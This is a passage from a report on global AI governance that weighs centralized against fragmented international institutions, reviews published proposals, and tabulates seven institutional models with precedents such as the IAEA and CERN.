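A central body is also a more attractive target for capture, because a company or government that controlled the only standard-setter could shape every rule, not just those of one forum among many. A central body could also be brittle, working until conditions change and then failing badly. An agency built on MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, which focuses on training runs, would already need new powers. Maas returns to this problem in a later book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, arguing that institutions must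 withstand the disruption that AI itself causes.

Having several bodies gives some protection against deadlock, but less than it would if their failures were unrelated. If two bodies each had a 20% chance of deadlock from unrelated causes, both would be deadlocked only 4% of the time. But Washington and Beijing could block action at both the UN and the G20, so a quarrel between them would probably disable both.

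Cihon, Maas and Kemp do not choose between centralization and fragmentation. They think a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could do good, but that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation. They expect fragmentation to continue for the time being and advise watching whether the bodies begin to coordinate.

### Strengthening what exists

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) prefer to strengthen what they call a weak regime complex. They see three obstacles to anything more ambitious: AI is central to competition between states, existing international institutions work badly, and governments disagree about priorities. They would therefore give these institutions more capacity and improve the links between them, hoping that progress in one would support progress in another. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* goes further. It regards the current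 decentralized efforts as beneficial and calls consolidation "premature and ill-suited" to the problem.

Separate bodies can link their rules in practical ways, which can keep the rules coherent without making them identical. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* gives the example of the G7's voluntary reporting framework, which can connect to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. A company could then describe its risk management once and use the same answers for both.

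This is the most realistic of the proposals, since it needs no new treaty. It helps less where governments refuse to recognize each other's documents, as the members of Pax Silica and WAICO might. It also cannot supply a function that no existing body performs, such as inspecting AI developers. Governments have not followed the advice very closely. Since 2024 they have added WAICO, Pax Silica, the UN panel and the Global Dialogue, and only the last two were designed to work together.

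### Seven kinds of institution

In the 2023 review *International AI Institutions*, Maas and José Jaime Villalobos sort proposals for an AI organization into seven models. Much of the argument over centralization doesn't distinguish between them. The table pairs each model with the problem it suits, a precedent, and the nearest equivalent for AI in December 2026.

| Model | Problem it suits | Precedent | Nearest AI equivalent |
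|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Governments disagree about the facts | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | UN scientific panel |
| Political consensus and norms | Governments have no shared view of acceptable conduct | UN climate conferences | Global Dialogue, AI summits |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | National rules clash or leave gaps | International Civil Aviation Organization | Network of testing institutes, which cannot set rules |
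| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | States gain by cheating | IAEA inspections | None |
| Stabilization and emergency response | Trouble spreads faster than one state can handle it | World Health Organization | US–China incident channel, not known to be working |
| Joint research | Work is too costly or too risky for states to do separately | CERN, the European physics laboratory | No comparable laboratory |
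| Distribution of benefits and access | Some states cannot afford or obtain the technology | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries | WAICO's planned training and matching of suppliers |

Some of these functions conflict. Inspectors need to be suspicious, while an aid agency needs good relations with the governments it helps. But combining inspection with aid can make a bargain possible. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants and helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation, and this help gives poorer states a reason to support an agency that inspects them. An AI organization that offered only inspections would offer little to most of WAICO's founders.

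### What needs a single home

Inspection and registration benefit most from being centralized, because a cheater will look for gaps between separate systems. Suppose one coalition records 10,000 chips leaving for a country in another coalition, which records 9,000 arriving. Each register looks complete to the coalition that keeps it, and only someone who sees both will notice that 1,000 chips are missing. A single register could start without universal membership, but it would need the states that make the chips and those that use them in large numbers, so it would still depend on the United States and China.

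Emergency contacts should also be in one list, though several bodies could still handle the response. Officials who discover a foreign agent in a hospital network should not have to work out whether to use the UN's directory, a police contact point or a company's email address.

Scientific assessment needs more of a mix of central and overlapping bodies. A single report that most governments recognize makes it harder for negotiators to choose their own facts, and a second team can catch its mistakes. That check is weaker while Yoshua Bengio helps lead both of the main reports on AI.

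Methods for testing AI are still immature, and rival institutes learn more by trying different ones than by adopting the same flawed test early. A common standard becomes more useful than further variety once a method works, or where machines must be able to identify each other, as with AI agents. Political talks also benefit from several venues as long as the main ones work by consensus, because a determined majority can leave a blocked forum and negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did.

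The case for competition is clearest for access to technology. If WAICO, BRICS and American companies all offer training and models, a poorer government can compare prices and refuse bad terms. But the programmes also duplicate work, since each needs its own staff and each donor wants its own reports, so a small ministry may spend much of its time on applications. A shared application form would reduce that burden without requiring the donors to merge.
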